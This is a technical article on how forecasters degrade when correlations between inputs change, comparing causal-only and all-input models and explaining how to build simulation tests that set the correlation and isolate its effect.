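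Even a small measurement error can shift much of the weight to *x*₂. In general the weight on *x*₂ is *ρv*/(1 − *ρ*² + *v*), where *v* is the variance of the measurement error, so it depends on how large *v* is compared with 1 − *ρ*². At a training correlation of 0.99, 1 − *ρ*² is only about 0.02, and a measurement error of that variance moves about half the weight to *x*₂. Including *x*₂ then lowers the excess on held-out in-distribution data from 0.02 to 0.01, but raises the excess at a test correlation of 0 from 0.02 to 0.50.

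### A cause that is missing altogether

As the measurement error grows, the reading becomes useless and the cause is effectively missing. At a training correlation of 0.9, the weight on *x*₂ rises to 0.9 and the excess error becomes 1.81 − 1.8*r*. This is 0.19 in distribution, 1.81 at a test correlation of 0, and 3.43 at −0.9. Without *x*₂, the forecaster can only predict the average, and its excess error is 1.0. The break-even correlation is now 0.45, half the training correlation, compared with about 0.81 when the measurement error is very small. A forecaster with a poor measurement of the cause therefore gains more from the proxy and still benefits from it after a larger drop in correlation, but it also loses more if the correlation disappears.

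In these examples the damage depends only on the test correlation. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives an example where it also depends on which variable changed. The target is *Y* = *C*₁ + *C*₂ + noise. The forecaster is given *C*₂ but not *C*₁, and it may also use a proxy *X* = *C*₁ − *C*₂ + noise, which does not affect *Y*. All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Adding *C*₂ to *X* gives *C*₁ plus noise, so the two inputs together give a rough estimate of the missing cause.

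Zuo and Wang generated small data sets, which they call environments, and changed one variable in each. They shifted the mean of *C*₁ by an amount between 0 and 4, or added noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 4 to either *C*₂ or *X*. They generated 20 training environments of 100 observations for each of the three types of change. They pooled all 60 to fit one forecaster on *C*₂ alone and another on *C*₂ and *X*, then tested both on 60 new environments covering the same range. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

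Their formulas give the expected results at the extremes. In this design, the second forecaster's weights are about 0.46 on *X* and 1.46 on *C*₂, whose true effect is 1. The errors below include the target's noise variance of 1.

| Change in use | Correlation of *C*₂ and *X* | Mean squared error, *C*₂ alone | Mean squared error, *C*₂ and *X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.58 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Mean of *C*₁ raised by 4 | −0.58 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
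| Noise of standard deviation 4 added to *C*₂ | −0.95 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Noise of standard deviation 4 added to *X* | −0.23 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

Extra noise in *C*₂ changes the correlation between the inputs considerably but doesn't harm the forecast. It moves *C*₂ and *X* by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum still estimates *C*₁ equally well. Extra noise in *X* makes that estimate worse, and the forecaster does better without *X* once the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 2, where the correlation between the inputs is about −0.38. A shift in the mean of *C*₁ leaves the correlation unchanged but causes the largest error in the table, 13.1 for the forecaster that uses only *C*₂. The shift also makes *X* more useful, because *X* reflects part of it.

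Across all the test environments, the average error was 3.38 with *C*₂ alone and 2.29 with *X* added. Adding the proxy lowers this average partly because only one of the three types of shift can make the proxy unreliable. In the environments with extra noise in *X*, the formulas give an average error of about 2.4 without the proxy and 2.8 with it.

### Worse than predicting the average

In the noisy-cause example, the forecaster does worse than predicting the average only after the correlation has reversed strongly. If the cause is missing, it does worse once the correlation falls below 0.45.

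In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for forecasts that give a probability distribution instead of a single value. They define a *nuisance* as a variable whose relationship with the target changes between training and use. In their example, the target *y* has variance 1, and the nuisance *z* equals *ay* plus noise of variance 0.5. The forecaster receives neither directly. Its two inputs are *y* − *z* plus noise of variance 1.5, and *y* + *z* plus noise of variance 0.5. They train at *a* = 1 and test at *a* = −1.

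In training, *z* follows *y*, so *y* cancels out of the first input and is doubled in the second. The best forecaster puts a weight of about 0.10 on the first input and 0.41 on the second. In use, the inputs swap roles, so the one with more weight no longer contains any information about *y*. Puli and colleagues proved that the forecaster then scores worse than one that ignores both inputs and always predicts the overall distribution of *y*.

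The score is the log-likelihood, which is higher when a forecast gave more probability to what happened, and which heavily penalises misplaced confidence. The forecaster's squared errors averaged 0.18 in training, and it uses that figure as the variance of its forecasts. In use, the squared errors average about 0.78. This is still below the 1.0 from predicting the average, so the forecaster would remain slightly useful if judged by squared error alone. But its stated variance is now far too small, so it scores worse than using no forecaster. This matters to an operator who uses forecast intervals to decide how much reserve power to hold.

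In this example, a forecaster that uses only the sum of the two inputs is safer. The sum is 2*y* plus noise, because *z* cancels, and the forecaster's squared error is 0.33 at every value of *a*. In distribution, that error is nearly twice that of the best available forecaster.

### The case for using only causes

Many researchers conclude from such examples that a forecaster should use only the causes of its target. The distribution of the target given its causes is the same in training and in use if the mechanism does not change, the inputs include every cause, and no hidden variable affects both the causes and the target. Even under these conditions, the target's relationship to an input that is only correlated with it can change.

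*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) sets out a stronger form of this argument before testing it. Under the assumptions above, the forecaster that uses the true causal rule has the smallest worst-case error over all shifts, however large, that change the inputs but leave the target's mechanism unchanged. If a forecaster puts any weight on a non-cause, shifting that input far enough can make the forecaster's error arbitrarily large.

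Some experiments support this. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) compares a model constrained by the causal structure with an unconstrained one when the correlations between inputs change. The unconstrained model had lower error in distribution but higher error out of distribution. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method that builds new inputs from recorded ones, guided by an estimated causal structure. When the inputs shifted but the mechanism stayed the same, the method's performance fell roughly a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest methods guided by correlation. The CAFE result is indirect evidence about which recorded inputs to keep, because the method constructs new ones and uses the causal structure only as a loose guide.

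### The case for using everything

The opposing view is that a forecaster should use every input that improves its predictions. The theory behind the causal rule assumes that all causes are available, which is rare, and proxies can make up for some of the missing ones. The causal rule also guards against arbitrarily large shifts, but the shifts in practice may be modest.

The main evidence comes from Nastl and Hardt, who tested models for 16 classification tasks, such as predicting diabetes, unemployment or death in hospital, on groups of people or institutions excluded from training. For each task, they used existing research to select the inputs that almost certainly influence the target. They also made a broader selection that added plausible causes and inputs that may be both cause and effect. For diabetes, the strict selection contained 4 of the 25 inputs, including education and former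 smoking, and the broader one contained 17, including obesity.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all inputs had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, within the margin of error. The broader selection matched or beat the strict one in every task. In five tasks, some inputs were effects of the target, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy on the new groups in all five. Training methods designed to find stable relationships did no better than ordinary models on the broader selection, in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them.

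Nastl and Hardt's result is strong evidence against using only a handful of well-established causes, but weaker evidence against the causal argument itself, because the strict selections left out so much. For death in hospital, the selection kept 5 of 7,491 inputs, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models trained on strict selections did little more than predict the most common class. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions probably fail in data like theirs. The shifts may also have been too mild to break the useful correlations. Zuo and Wang cite an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favour ordinary fitting for this reason.

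*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) favours causal inputs but reports a similar result. It presents a model restricted to direct causes, trained on younger patients and tested on those aged 76 and over. A version of the same model with all inputs did even better.

Methods that search for stable inputs can also fail to find any. Zuo and Wang applied one, invariant causal prediction, to 17,378 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington. It found no set of weather inputs whose relationship with rentals was the same every day, so it predicted the average. Its mean squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for least squares on all four weather inputs. Weather surely affects cycling, but the inputs left out other causes of rentals, such as the hour of the day. When a missing cause varies from day to day, even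 the relationship between rentals and a true cause can look unstable.

### What decides between them

The causal argument limits the worst error over all possible shifts, while the experiments measure the error under particular shifts that occurred. Someone building a forecaster needs to know how complete and accurate the data on the causes are, and how likely the other inputs are to lose their correlation with the target.

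In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) show how the size of the shift determines the choice in a simple case. The target is the sum of two causes plus noise. Two further inputs are effects of the target, each equal to the target plus its own noise, and every noise term has variance 1. When the model is used, the means of both causes rise by *t*, and the first effect rises by a further *t* unrelated to the target. The second effect keeps its old relationship with the target.

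A forecaster that uses only the two causes has a mean squared error of 1 for every *t*. Adding the stable effect lowers this to 0.5, also for every *t*. A forecaster with all four inputs has an error of 1/3 + *t*²/9, which grows without limit as *t* increases. It is the best of the three when *t* is below about 1.2, and it is still better than the causes-only forecaster up to about 2.4. Using only the causes is never the best choice in this example, even though all the causes are available, because an effect of the target can also have a stable relationship with it.

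Methods that search for stable inputs often do worse than ordinary fitting, and Kostin and colleagues give two reasons. The stable set usually cannot be identified from the training data, and a forecaster restricted to that set may predict poorly in the conditions where it is used. In their example, the training data come from two sources that differ only in the first cause, so invariant causal prediction selects that cause alone. The resulting forecaster omits the second cause, and its error grows without limit as that cause shifts.

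A builder who cannot predict the shift can still compare the possible gain and loss from using *x*₂. In the noisy-cause example, including *x*₂ reduces the expected squared error by about 0.09 if the correlation stays at 0.9 and increases it by about 0.43 if the correlation falls to 0. If these are the only two possibilities, dropping *x*₂ gives a lower expected error when the chance of the correlation disappearing exceeds about 18 per cent. With more possibilities, only the average test correlation matters for the expected error, because the excess error is linear in the correlation *r*. Keeping *x*₂ is better if that average is above 0.74, unless a rare large failure would do much more harm than its squared error suggests.

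Observed outcomes from the new conditions can replace some of this guesswork. Kostin and colleagues proved that choosing reliably between two linear forecasters takes on the order of 1/Δ new observations, where Δ is the difference between the forecasters' errors in the new conditions. With far fewer observations, no method can reliably get the benefit of the better forecaster. Their procedure also needs a minimum number of observations that grows with the number of inputs. By the 1/Δ rule, choosing whether to keep *x*₂ takes roughly eighteen times as many observations at a test correlation of 0.7 as at 0, but a wrong choice at 0.7 adds only about 0.02 to the error.

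## Building a test in which the correlation can be set

Formulas exist for the excess error of least squares, ridge regression and a few other simple forecasters, but the excess error of a neural network or a large collection of decision trees has to be measured. Historical data are rarely enough for this, because they contain only the correlations that happened to occur and nobody knows the true rule. In simulated data, the person building the test chooses the correlations and the true rule.

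### The procedure

1. Choose the rule that produces the target. A simple choice is *x*₁ plus noise of variance 1, with a second input *x*₂ that has no effect.
2. Choose a way to tie the inputs together.
3. Fix everything else, including each input's own distribution, the noise variance, the number of observations, the number of inputs and the training settings.
4. Train a forecaster at each of several correlations, such as 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99.
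5. Test every forecaster on a grid of correlations that includes 0 and the reverse of each training correlation.
6. Repeat with new random numbers.
7. Report the error for every combination of training and test correlation.

A test builder who knows the true rule can measure the excess error directly by comparing forecasts with the rule's output instead of with noisy outcomes. If the forecasts are compared with noisy outcomes, an excess of 0.01 is hard to detect when the noise variance is 1.

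The rule can also come from a model fitted to real data. *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021) fits a logistic regression with a ridge penalty and treats the result as the true rule. This makes the simulation more realistic, but ridge regression spreads an effect across correlated inputs, so the rule may favour ridge regression in a comparison of methods.

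The same study shows why step 3 needs care. Its larger input sets were also more strongly correlated, so comparing large sets with small ones would have confounded the effects of size and correlation. The researchers therefore generated a weakly correlated version of each large set and a strongly correlated version of each small one. *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) varied the number of correlated inputs while keeping the total at six, and then raised the total to twenty. Neither change had much effect on the estimate of the main coefficient, whereas sample size had a large effect. But the paper's results concern coefficient estimates rather than forecasts after a correlation shift, so it is safer to keep both the number of correlated inputs and the total number of inputs fixed.

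Most of the training correlations in step 4 should be high, because correlations below 0.9 do little harm to least squares. A correlation of 0.7 is still worth including because it is a traditional threshold for worrying about correlated inputs. Dormann, Elith and colleagues assess that threshold in *Collinearity* (2013).

For the simple rule in step 1, the formula for least squares gives these expected excess errors with 200 observations:

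| Training correlation | Test −0.99 | Test −0.9 | Test −0.5 | Test 0 | Test 0.5 | Test 0.9 | Test 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

Each row shows how one forecaster's results change as the correlation shifts. In the last row, a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 is enough to multiply the excess by more than five. Each column compares forecasters on the same test data. In the columns for 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, one forecaster was trained at the same correlation as the test data. Comparing the others with it matters when a cause is missing or badly measured, because the lowest achievable error then depends on the correlation.

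The test needs the most repetitions where the excess is largest. At a training correlation of 0.99 and a test correlation of 0, the excess varies so much between training sets that an average over 50 sets has a standard error of about 20 per cent of its value. Reducing this to 5 per cent takes about 800 training sets. Reusing the same random numbers for every correlation makes comparisons between correlations more precise, because only *x*₂ then changes within a repetition.

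A study with many test sets may need to summarize its results. Kuang and colleagues report the average root mean squared error over all test sets and its standard deviation, which they call the stability error. Both depend on the grid of test correlations. Adding test correlations close to the training correlation usually improves the average even if the forecaster is unchanged, so the summary should not replace the table.

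### Five ways to tie two inputs

The simplest method is a *Gaussian pair*. Draw *x*₁ and *e* independently from a standard normal distribution and set

*x*₂ = *ρx*₁ + √(1 − *ρ*²) *e*.

*x*₂ has variance *ρ*² + (1 − *ρ*²) = 1 for every *ρ*, and its correlation with *x*₁ is *ρ*. For more inputs, the builder can draw from a multivariate normal distribution with a chosen covariance matrix. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019) does this, training at one correlation and testing at others. Some combinations of correlations are impossible. If ten inputs all have the same correlation with each other, that correlation cannot be below −1/9, because the variance of their sum would then be negative. A test with a strong reversal therefore needs inputs arranged in pairs.

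Real inputs such as rainfall or prices are often far from normal. A *copula* describes the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions. With a Gaussian copula, we draw a Gaussian pair *z*₁ and *z*₂, convert each value to its percentile in the normal distribution, and replace it with the value at the same percentile of that input's chosen distribution. This gives *x*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ⁻¹(Φ(*z*ᵢ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *F*ᵢ is the cumulative distribution of input *i*. Each input keeps its chosen distribution at every correlation.

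The conversion changes the correlation. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and both inputs follow a standard lognormal distribution, which is strongly skewed, the inputs have a correlation of 0.85. At −0.9 the inputs have a correlation of −0.35, and no correlation between *z*₁ and *z*₂ can bring it below −0.37, so a full reversal is impossible. Rank correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of their size, is the same whichever continuous distribution the inputs follow, so it is a better label for tests with skewed inputs.

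A *common cause* ties inputs in the way that season ties temperature and daylight. Draw *c*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ independently from a standard normal distribution and set

*x*₁ = *a*₁*c* + √(1 − *a*₁²) *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *a*₂*c* + √(1 − *a*₂²) *e*₂.

The square roots keep both variances at 1, and the correlation is *a*₁*a*₂. Setting both strengths to √0.9, or about 0.95, gives a correlation of 0.9. An easy mistake is to leave out the square roots and set each input to *kc* plus standard noise. A correlation of 0.9 then requires *k* = 3, which also raises the variance of each input to 10.

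If *c* affects the target only through *x*₁, these data have exactly the same distribution as a Gaussian pair. The method becomes useful when *c* also affects the target directly and the forecaster does not receive *c*. Suppose the target is *x*₁ + *c* plus noise, and the links from *c* to *x*₁ and *x*₂ both have strength √0.9. With unlimited data, least squares gives *x*₂ a weight of about 0.50, and the excess error is 0.05 in distribution. Cutting either the link to *x*₂ alone or both links makes the test correlation 0. The excess error rises to 0.55 if only the link to *x*₂ is cut, and to 1.50 if both are. When the cause is hidden, the builder therefore has to report which links changed as well as the correlation.

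*Biased selection* starts with many candidate samples and keeps only some of them. Kuang and colleagues keep each candidate with probability

|*b*|^(−5*D*), where *D* = |*f* − sign(*b*) *x*₂|.

Here *f* is the value of the true rule without noise, and *b* is a bias rate whose absolute value lies between 1 and 3. The selection favours samples in which *x*₂ is close to *f* if *b* is positive, and close to −*f* if *b* is negative. If the selection involves several inputs, the probabilities multiply. At a bias rate of 1.7, a candidate is kept with probability 0.77 if *D* = 0.1 and with probability 0.07 if *D* = 1.

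The builder has to measure the resulting correlation, because the bias rate is not itself a correlation. If the target is *x*₁ plus noise and the candidates are independent standard normal pairs, a bias rate of 1.7 keeps about a fifth of them and produces a correlation of about 0.81. A rate of 3 produces a correlation of about 0.94. Selection also narrows the inputs, and at a rate of 1.7 the variance of each falls from 1 to about 0.55. The reversed test set, at −1.7, has the same variances, but unselected data do not. The builder can shuffle the values of *x*₂ among the selected samples to get a test set with the same variances and no correlation.

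The formula uses *f* rather than the noisy target because selecting on the noisy target would make *x*₂ carry information about the noise in the selected samples. Least squares would then give *x*₂ weight even with unlimited data and a perfectly measured cause.

In a *mixture*, *x*₂ equals *x*₁ in a fraction *p* of the samples and is an independent draw in the rest. If both inputs have variance 1, the correlation is *p*. Using −*x*₁ instead of *x*₁ in that fraction gives a correlation of −*p*.

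A mixture and a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.9 have the same covariance matrix, so least squares does about equally well on large samples of either. Other forecasters may do much better on the mixture. In the Gaussian pair, *x*₁ and *x*₂ usually differ slightly, and they differ by more than 2 in only about one sample in 130,000. In the mixture, they are equal in nine samples out of ten, and the remaining tenth are counterexamples, in which *x*₂ is independent of *x*₁. They differ by more than 2 in about 16 of every 1,000 samples from the mixture. A neural network trained on a few thousand samples therefore has examples of what happens when the inputs differ widely only if the samples come from the mixture.

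The contrast is stronger if the forecaster receives a noisy reading of *x*₁ instead of *x*₁ itself. In the mixture, a flexible forecaster can learn to rely on *x*₂ when it roughly agrees with the reading and to ignore it otherwise. It cannot learn this from a Gaussian pair with Gaussian measurement error, because the best rule there is a fixed weighted sum. A forecaster that passes a test built from a mixture may therefore still fail when its inputs have always moved closely together.

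### Time series

In a time series, a correlation can refer to the levels of the inputs or to the shocks that move them. In a *first-order autoregression*, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a new shock, *x*ₜ = *φx*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ. If two series have the same coefficient *φ*, the correlation between their levels equals the correlation between their shocks. With different coefficients *φ*₁ and *φ*₂, the correlation between the shocks is multiplied by

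√((1 − *φ*₁²)(1 − *φ*₂²)) / (1 − *φ*₁*φ*₂).

If two first-order autoregressive series have coefficients of 0.95 and 0.5, shocks with a correlation of 0.9 produce levels with a correlation of only 0.46. A shared seasonal pattern can also make the levels of two series correlated when their shocks are independent. The builder should say which correlation the test sets, and should also measure the correlation in the form the forecaster receives, whether levels or changes from one step to the next.

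Slowly varying series also correlate by chance. For two independent series of length *n*, the variance of the sample correlation is approximately 1/*n* times the sum, over all positive and negative lags, of the product of their autocorrelations. If both series are first-order autoregressions with coefficient *φ*, that sum is (1 + *φ*²)/(1 − *φ*²), or about 19.5 when *φ* is 0.95, so 500 steps estimate the correlation about as precisely as 26 independent observations. About one pair of unrelated series in twenty will have a sample correlation beyond ±0.39, compared with ±0.09 for 500 independent observations. A training set built to have a correlation of 0 may therefore have a substantial one. To reduce this error, the builder can use many separate short series or about 9,800 steps, which are equivalent to 500 independent observations, and should in any case record the correlation in each training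 set.

The least-squares formula still holds for slow inputs if the noise is independent from one step to the next. If the noise is instead an autoregression with the same coefficient as the inputs, 0.95, the expected excess in a long series is about 20 times what the formula gives. A forecaster that receives past values of the target also has another correlated input, even if the builder generated only two. For example, if the target is *x*₁ plus independent noise of variance 1, yesterday's target has a correlation of 0.67 with today's *x*₁.

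The levels also respond slowly when the correlation between shocks changes. Suppose two series have coefficients of 0.95, and the correlation between their shocks is 0.99 during training and 0 from the first test step. The correlation between their levels is then multiplied by *φ*² at each step and averages about 0.35 over the first 24 steps. A test on those steps mostly measures the effect of a smaller shift than the one intended. The builder can wait about 50 steps before scoring, or apply the Gaussian-pair formula directly to the levels, with a slow series in place of *e*. The second option changes the correlation at once but makes *x*₂ jump at that point.

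### Controls and common faults

Every test should include two forecasters whose errors the builder can calculate in advance. The first is a least-squares forecaster that receives only the true cause. With 200 training observations and a noise variance of 1, its expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by about 0.005 at every training and test correlation. If its measured error varies across these correlations by more than chance would explain, something other than the correlation has changed.

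The second is least squares on both inputs, which should reproduce the table above except for mixtures with few counterexamples. Fitting an intercept adds about 0.005 to every entry. At *p* = 0.99, about one in seven training sets of 200 examples contains no counterexample, and least squares then has no unique answer. For the other training sets, the exact version of the formula, which uses the actual training inputs, still gives the expected excess.

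These controls can expose several common faults, such as a task whose difficulty changes with the correlation. If the target is *x*₁ + *x*₂ plus noise of variance 1, the variance of its predictable part is 2 + 2*ρ*. The inputs then explain two-thirds of the target's variance at a correlation of 0, four-fifths at 0.99 and only 2 per cent at −0.99. A score that divides the error by the target's variance will therefore change a great deal even for a perfect forecaster. Adjusting the noise to keep the explained share constant does not help, because the excess error of least squares is proportional to the noise variance. Keeping the noise fixed and reporting the excess error without scaling is simpler.

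Test inputs can also leave the range covered in training. Even when nothing about an input's distribution changes, about 1 per cent of its new values fall outside the range of 200 training values. For a flexible forecaster, those few samples may contribute much of the squared error. The builder can exclude them or use a copula with bounded inputs. (Some benchmarks leave the range on purpose, as Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) do in *WhatIf-Bench*, but then the result does not isolate a correlation shift.)

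Testing at a single correlation can leave the cause of a failure unclear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration from Human-Interpretable Representations*, simulated curves with two parameters and trained forecasters at six correlations between the parameters, from 0 to 0.99. They kept the parameters' variances fixed, as a good test should, but tested only at a correlation of 0. If a forecaster trained at 0.99 does badly there, it may depend on the correlation, or it may be worse in all conditions. Testing it at 0.99 as well would distinguish these explanations, and testing at intermediate and negative values would show how quickly performance worsens as the correlation changes.

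The builder should choose penalties and stopping times on held-out data that has the training correlation. Choosing them on the test grid uses information about the future correlation that may not be available in practice, and makes the forecaster look more robust than it is.

### Generators that change one factor at a time

Comparing two simulated data sets is informative only if they differ solely in the property being tested. A program that draws all its random numbers from one stream can easily break this condition, because it may change the underlying series when the user switches on an extra feature. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library designed to prevent this. The library contains 32 generators of synthetic time series and can add sudden changes, anomalies and missing values to the series they produce.

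Before generating anything, the library's main procedure assigns each series one random seed for its underlying values and a separate seed for each kind of disturbance, even those the user has switched off. Switching a disturbance on therefore doesn't change the underlying series or the other disturbances.

Sprangers and colleagues used this approach to test the effect of sudden shifts in level. They generated 300 monthly series of 144 observations and a copy of each with one shift added, and checked that the copies matched bit for bit before the shift. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months. For NHITS, a neural network that used only the 18 months before the forecast, a shift 36 months before the forecast raised the scaled error by 0.01, from 0.72, while a shift 6 months before raised it by 1.39. For AutoETS, a statistical method that uses the whole history, the error rose by 0.07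 and 0.15. Because the series were otherwise identical, these differences come from the shift and from how each method uses the past.

Before version 0.2.0, some of the library's generators drew all three disturbances from one stream of random numbers, so switching one on could change another, which is the kind of fault the library is meant to prevent. The affected generators included the two that explicitly set dependence between series, one using a copula and the other a vector autoregression, in which each series depends on past values of all the series. The developers have since added an automatic check for this fault. Repetitions of an experiment may still reuse some of the same random numbers if their seeds are close together, such as 1, 2 and 3, because the library's ready-made collections of generators add offsets of up to about 2,000 to the user's seed. Seeds need to be further apart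 than the largest offset to avoid this.

Sprangers and colleagues reviewed 11 other generators and found that none fully met more than two of their four requirements, which also cover output format, reproducibility and the choice of generating processes. The comparison is not independent, because they set the requirements and work for Nixtla, which develops SynForecast.

None of their experiments varied the correlation between inputs. Both the copula and the vector autoregression can produce correlated series, but changing the correlation means changing the generator's settings. The underlying series is guaranteed to stay identical only when the changes are to the disturbances added later. The copula generator also offers a *t* copula, which makes extreme values of different inputs more likely to occur together, and its inputs are not independent even at a correlation of 0. For a first test,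 a builder can get exact pairing with a few lines of code that store *x*₁, *e* and the target's noise and recalculate only *x*₂ for each correlation.

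## Results of tests that raise the correlation step by step

Dormann and colleagues compared 23 methods on 4,000 simulated data sets in which they controlled how strongly the inputs correlated. Each data set had 1,000 observations and 21 inputs, with one input unrelated to the rest and four groups of five correlated inputs. According to their supplement, they built each group by drawing the first input from a uniform distribution, adding random noise to it to get the second, adding noise to the second to get the third, and so on. Less noise made the inputs in a group more strongly correlated. They used eight noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.5 down to 0.002.

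At a noise level of 0.5, the correlations within a group run from 0.28 to 0.88 and average 0.59. At 0.1, they run from 0.82 to 0.96 and average 0.91. Six of the eight noise levels produce correlations at least that strong, so the experiment mostly covers very high correlations.

The target followed one of five rules. The simplest had a single linear effect, and the others added more inputs, curved effects or an interaction between two inputs. Noise in the target had a standard deviation of 0.5, so even a perfect forecaster would have a root mean squared error of about 0.5.

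Dormann and colleagues then tested each trained model on five data sets. The first had the same correlations as the training data. The second had slightly stronger correlations, produced by halving the noise level, and the third had slightly weaker ones, produced by doubling it. In the fourth, the correlation was weaker only among high values, and in the fifth, all inputs were independent.

On the first three test sets, average error did not rise with the training correlation. Doubling a noise level of 0.1 lowers the average correlation from 0.91 to 0.78, so a drop of that size did little harm, and some natural shifts are no larger. Dormann and colleagues found that the correlation between daily temperature and rainfall in four American cities drifted by about 0.2 over decades and sometimes changed sign, while a correlation of about 0.8 between temperature and the dryness of the air moved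 by only 0.1. But on the test sets where the correlation loosened unevenly or disappeared, error rose substantially with the training correlation and varied much more between data sets.

### How the methods compared

Dormann and colleagues published the errors as plots, with the methods ordered by median error across all rules and correlation levels. The table gives the ranks of eleven methods, where 1 is the lowest error and 23 the highest.

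| Method | Rank with training correlations | Rank with independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold selection at 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Lasso | 10 | 3 |
| Ridge regression | 9 | 4 |
| Sliced inverse regression | 18 | 5 |
| Generalised additive model | 14 | 6 |
| Ordinary regression with stepwise selection | 7 | 10 |
| Partial least squares | 15 | 12 |
| Random forest | 20 | 15 |
| Principal component regression | 13 | 17 |
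| Boosted trees | 22 | 18 |
| Latent root regression | 12 | 21 |

*Threshold selection* finds pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.7 and drops the input in each pair that predicts the target less well on its own. The *lasso* penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. A *generalised additive model* fits a smooth curve to each input and adds the curves. *Random forests* and *boosted trees* combine many decision trees.

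Most methods did well when the training correlations held, so the ranks in that column reflect small differences. They also poorly predict the ranks in the other column, with a rank correlation of about 0.45 across all 23 methods.

Ridge regression still forecast well when the correlations disappeared. Dormann and colleagues also ranked the methods by R², the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and ridge came first both with the training correlations and with independent inputs. It ranked lower by squared error, partly because its forecasts varied too little. R² does not penalize this fault, which would matter to a grid operator planning for peak demand.

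Sliced inverse regression, partial least squares, principal component regression and latent root regression are *latent-variable methods*, which replace the inputs with a few combinations of them. Ecologists often recommend such methods for correlated inputs, but as a group they did no better than ordinary regression. Principal component regression illustrates why, because it keeps the combinations that vary most in training and usually discards the differences between correlated inputs. It therefore tends to spread one input's effect over all the inputs correlated with it. If the true weight is 1 on one of five correlated inputs and 0 on the others, but the forecaster puts 0.2 on each, the excess error is 0.8 once the inputs are independent, more than three times the noise variance of 0.25.

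The tree methods had higher errors than most regressions even when the correlations stayed the same. Random forest also fitted its training data much better than its test data. Dormann and colleagues suspect that their settings contributed, because they made 20 of the 21 inputs available at each split instead of the usual third. The test with independent inputs may also have been harder for trees because of how those inputs were distributed. The paper gives only their mean and standard deviation, but if they were normally distributed, about one value in twelve would fall outside the range of a uniform training input, where a tree can only repeat its nearest prediction.

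Threshold selection did best, but the experiment favoured it because in four of the five rules, at most one input per group affected the target. Dropping the others therefore lost nothing as long as the method kept the right one. For the simplest rule, we calculate that threshold selection would choose the true cause over its closest neighbour about 99 per cent of the time at a noise level of 0.02, 86 per cent at 0.01 and 59 per cent at 0.002. A wrong choice produces an excess error of about 2 on independent inputs, eight times the noise variance. Ranking by the median hides these failures if they occur in fewer than half of the data sets.

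The methods ranked differently on real data. Dormann and colleagues also predicted where black grouse live in Europe from 18 climate variables, holding out a random part of the records. Random forest did best, and most methods had an R² between 0.50 and 0.70, compared with 0.42 for threshold selection. The climate variables did not fall into neat groups, so dropping one probably lost more information. But a random split keeps the correlations the same, so this result cannot show which method would do best in a new climate.

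Dormann and colleagues conclude in their abstract that all the approaches they tested predicted worse when the correlations changed, but their reference model was an exception. They gave it the exact terms of the true rule, so that it only had to estimate the weights, and report a near-perfect fit on every test set. They conclude that correlated inputs do no harm if the form of the relationship is known.

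That conclusion seems too general. In four of the rules, no two of the reference model's inputs came from the same group, so it had no correlated inputs to separate. The fifth rule has two pairs of correlated causes. At a noise level of 0.01, the least-squares formula gives an average excess of about 0.5, twice the noise variance, for that rule on independent inputs. Knowing the correct form helps mainly because the builder then knows which inputs to leave out.

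### The evidence for the 0.7 rule

Many analysts drop one of two inputs when their correlation reaches 0.7, although others have used thresholds from 0.4 to 0.85. In their abstract, Dormann and colleagues call 0.7 an appropriate indicator of when correlated inputs begin to distort estimates and predictions severely. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they support the rule "at least for similar collinearity structures in the test data", but correlated inputs do little damage when the correlations stay similar.

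The experiment could not locate a threshold precisely. Selection at 0.4 and at 0.7 gave nearly identical results, because inputs in the same group usually correlated above 0.7 and inputs in different groups hardly correlated.

The paper bases its support for 0.7 partly on the *condition number*, the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. Nearly all methods did well when the condition number was below 10, a value the paper treats as roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.7. In the paper's design, the condition number passes 10 as the noise level falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the average correlation within a group rises from 0.78 to 0.91. With only two inputs, it reaches 10 at a correlation of 0.98.

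The least-squares formula gives another estimate of the correlation level at which forecasts start to get worse. The next table applies it to a linear regression on all 21 inputs, with the sample size and noise that Dormann and colleagues used. When the test data have the same correlations as the training data, the root mean squared error is 0.51 at every correlation level.

| Noise level | Average correlation within a group | Root mean squared error, independent inputs |
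|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 1.39 |

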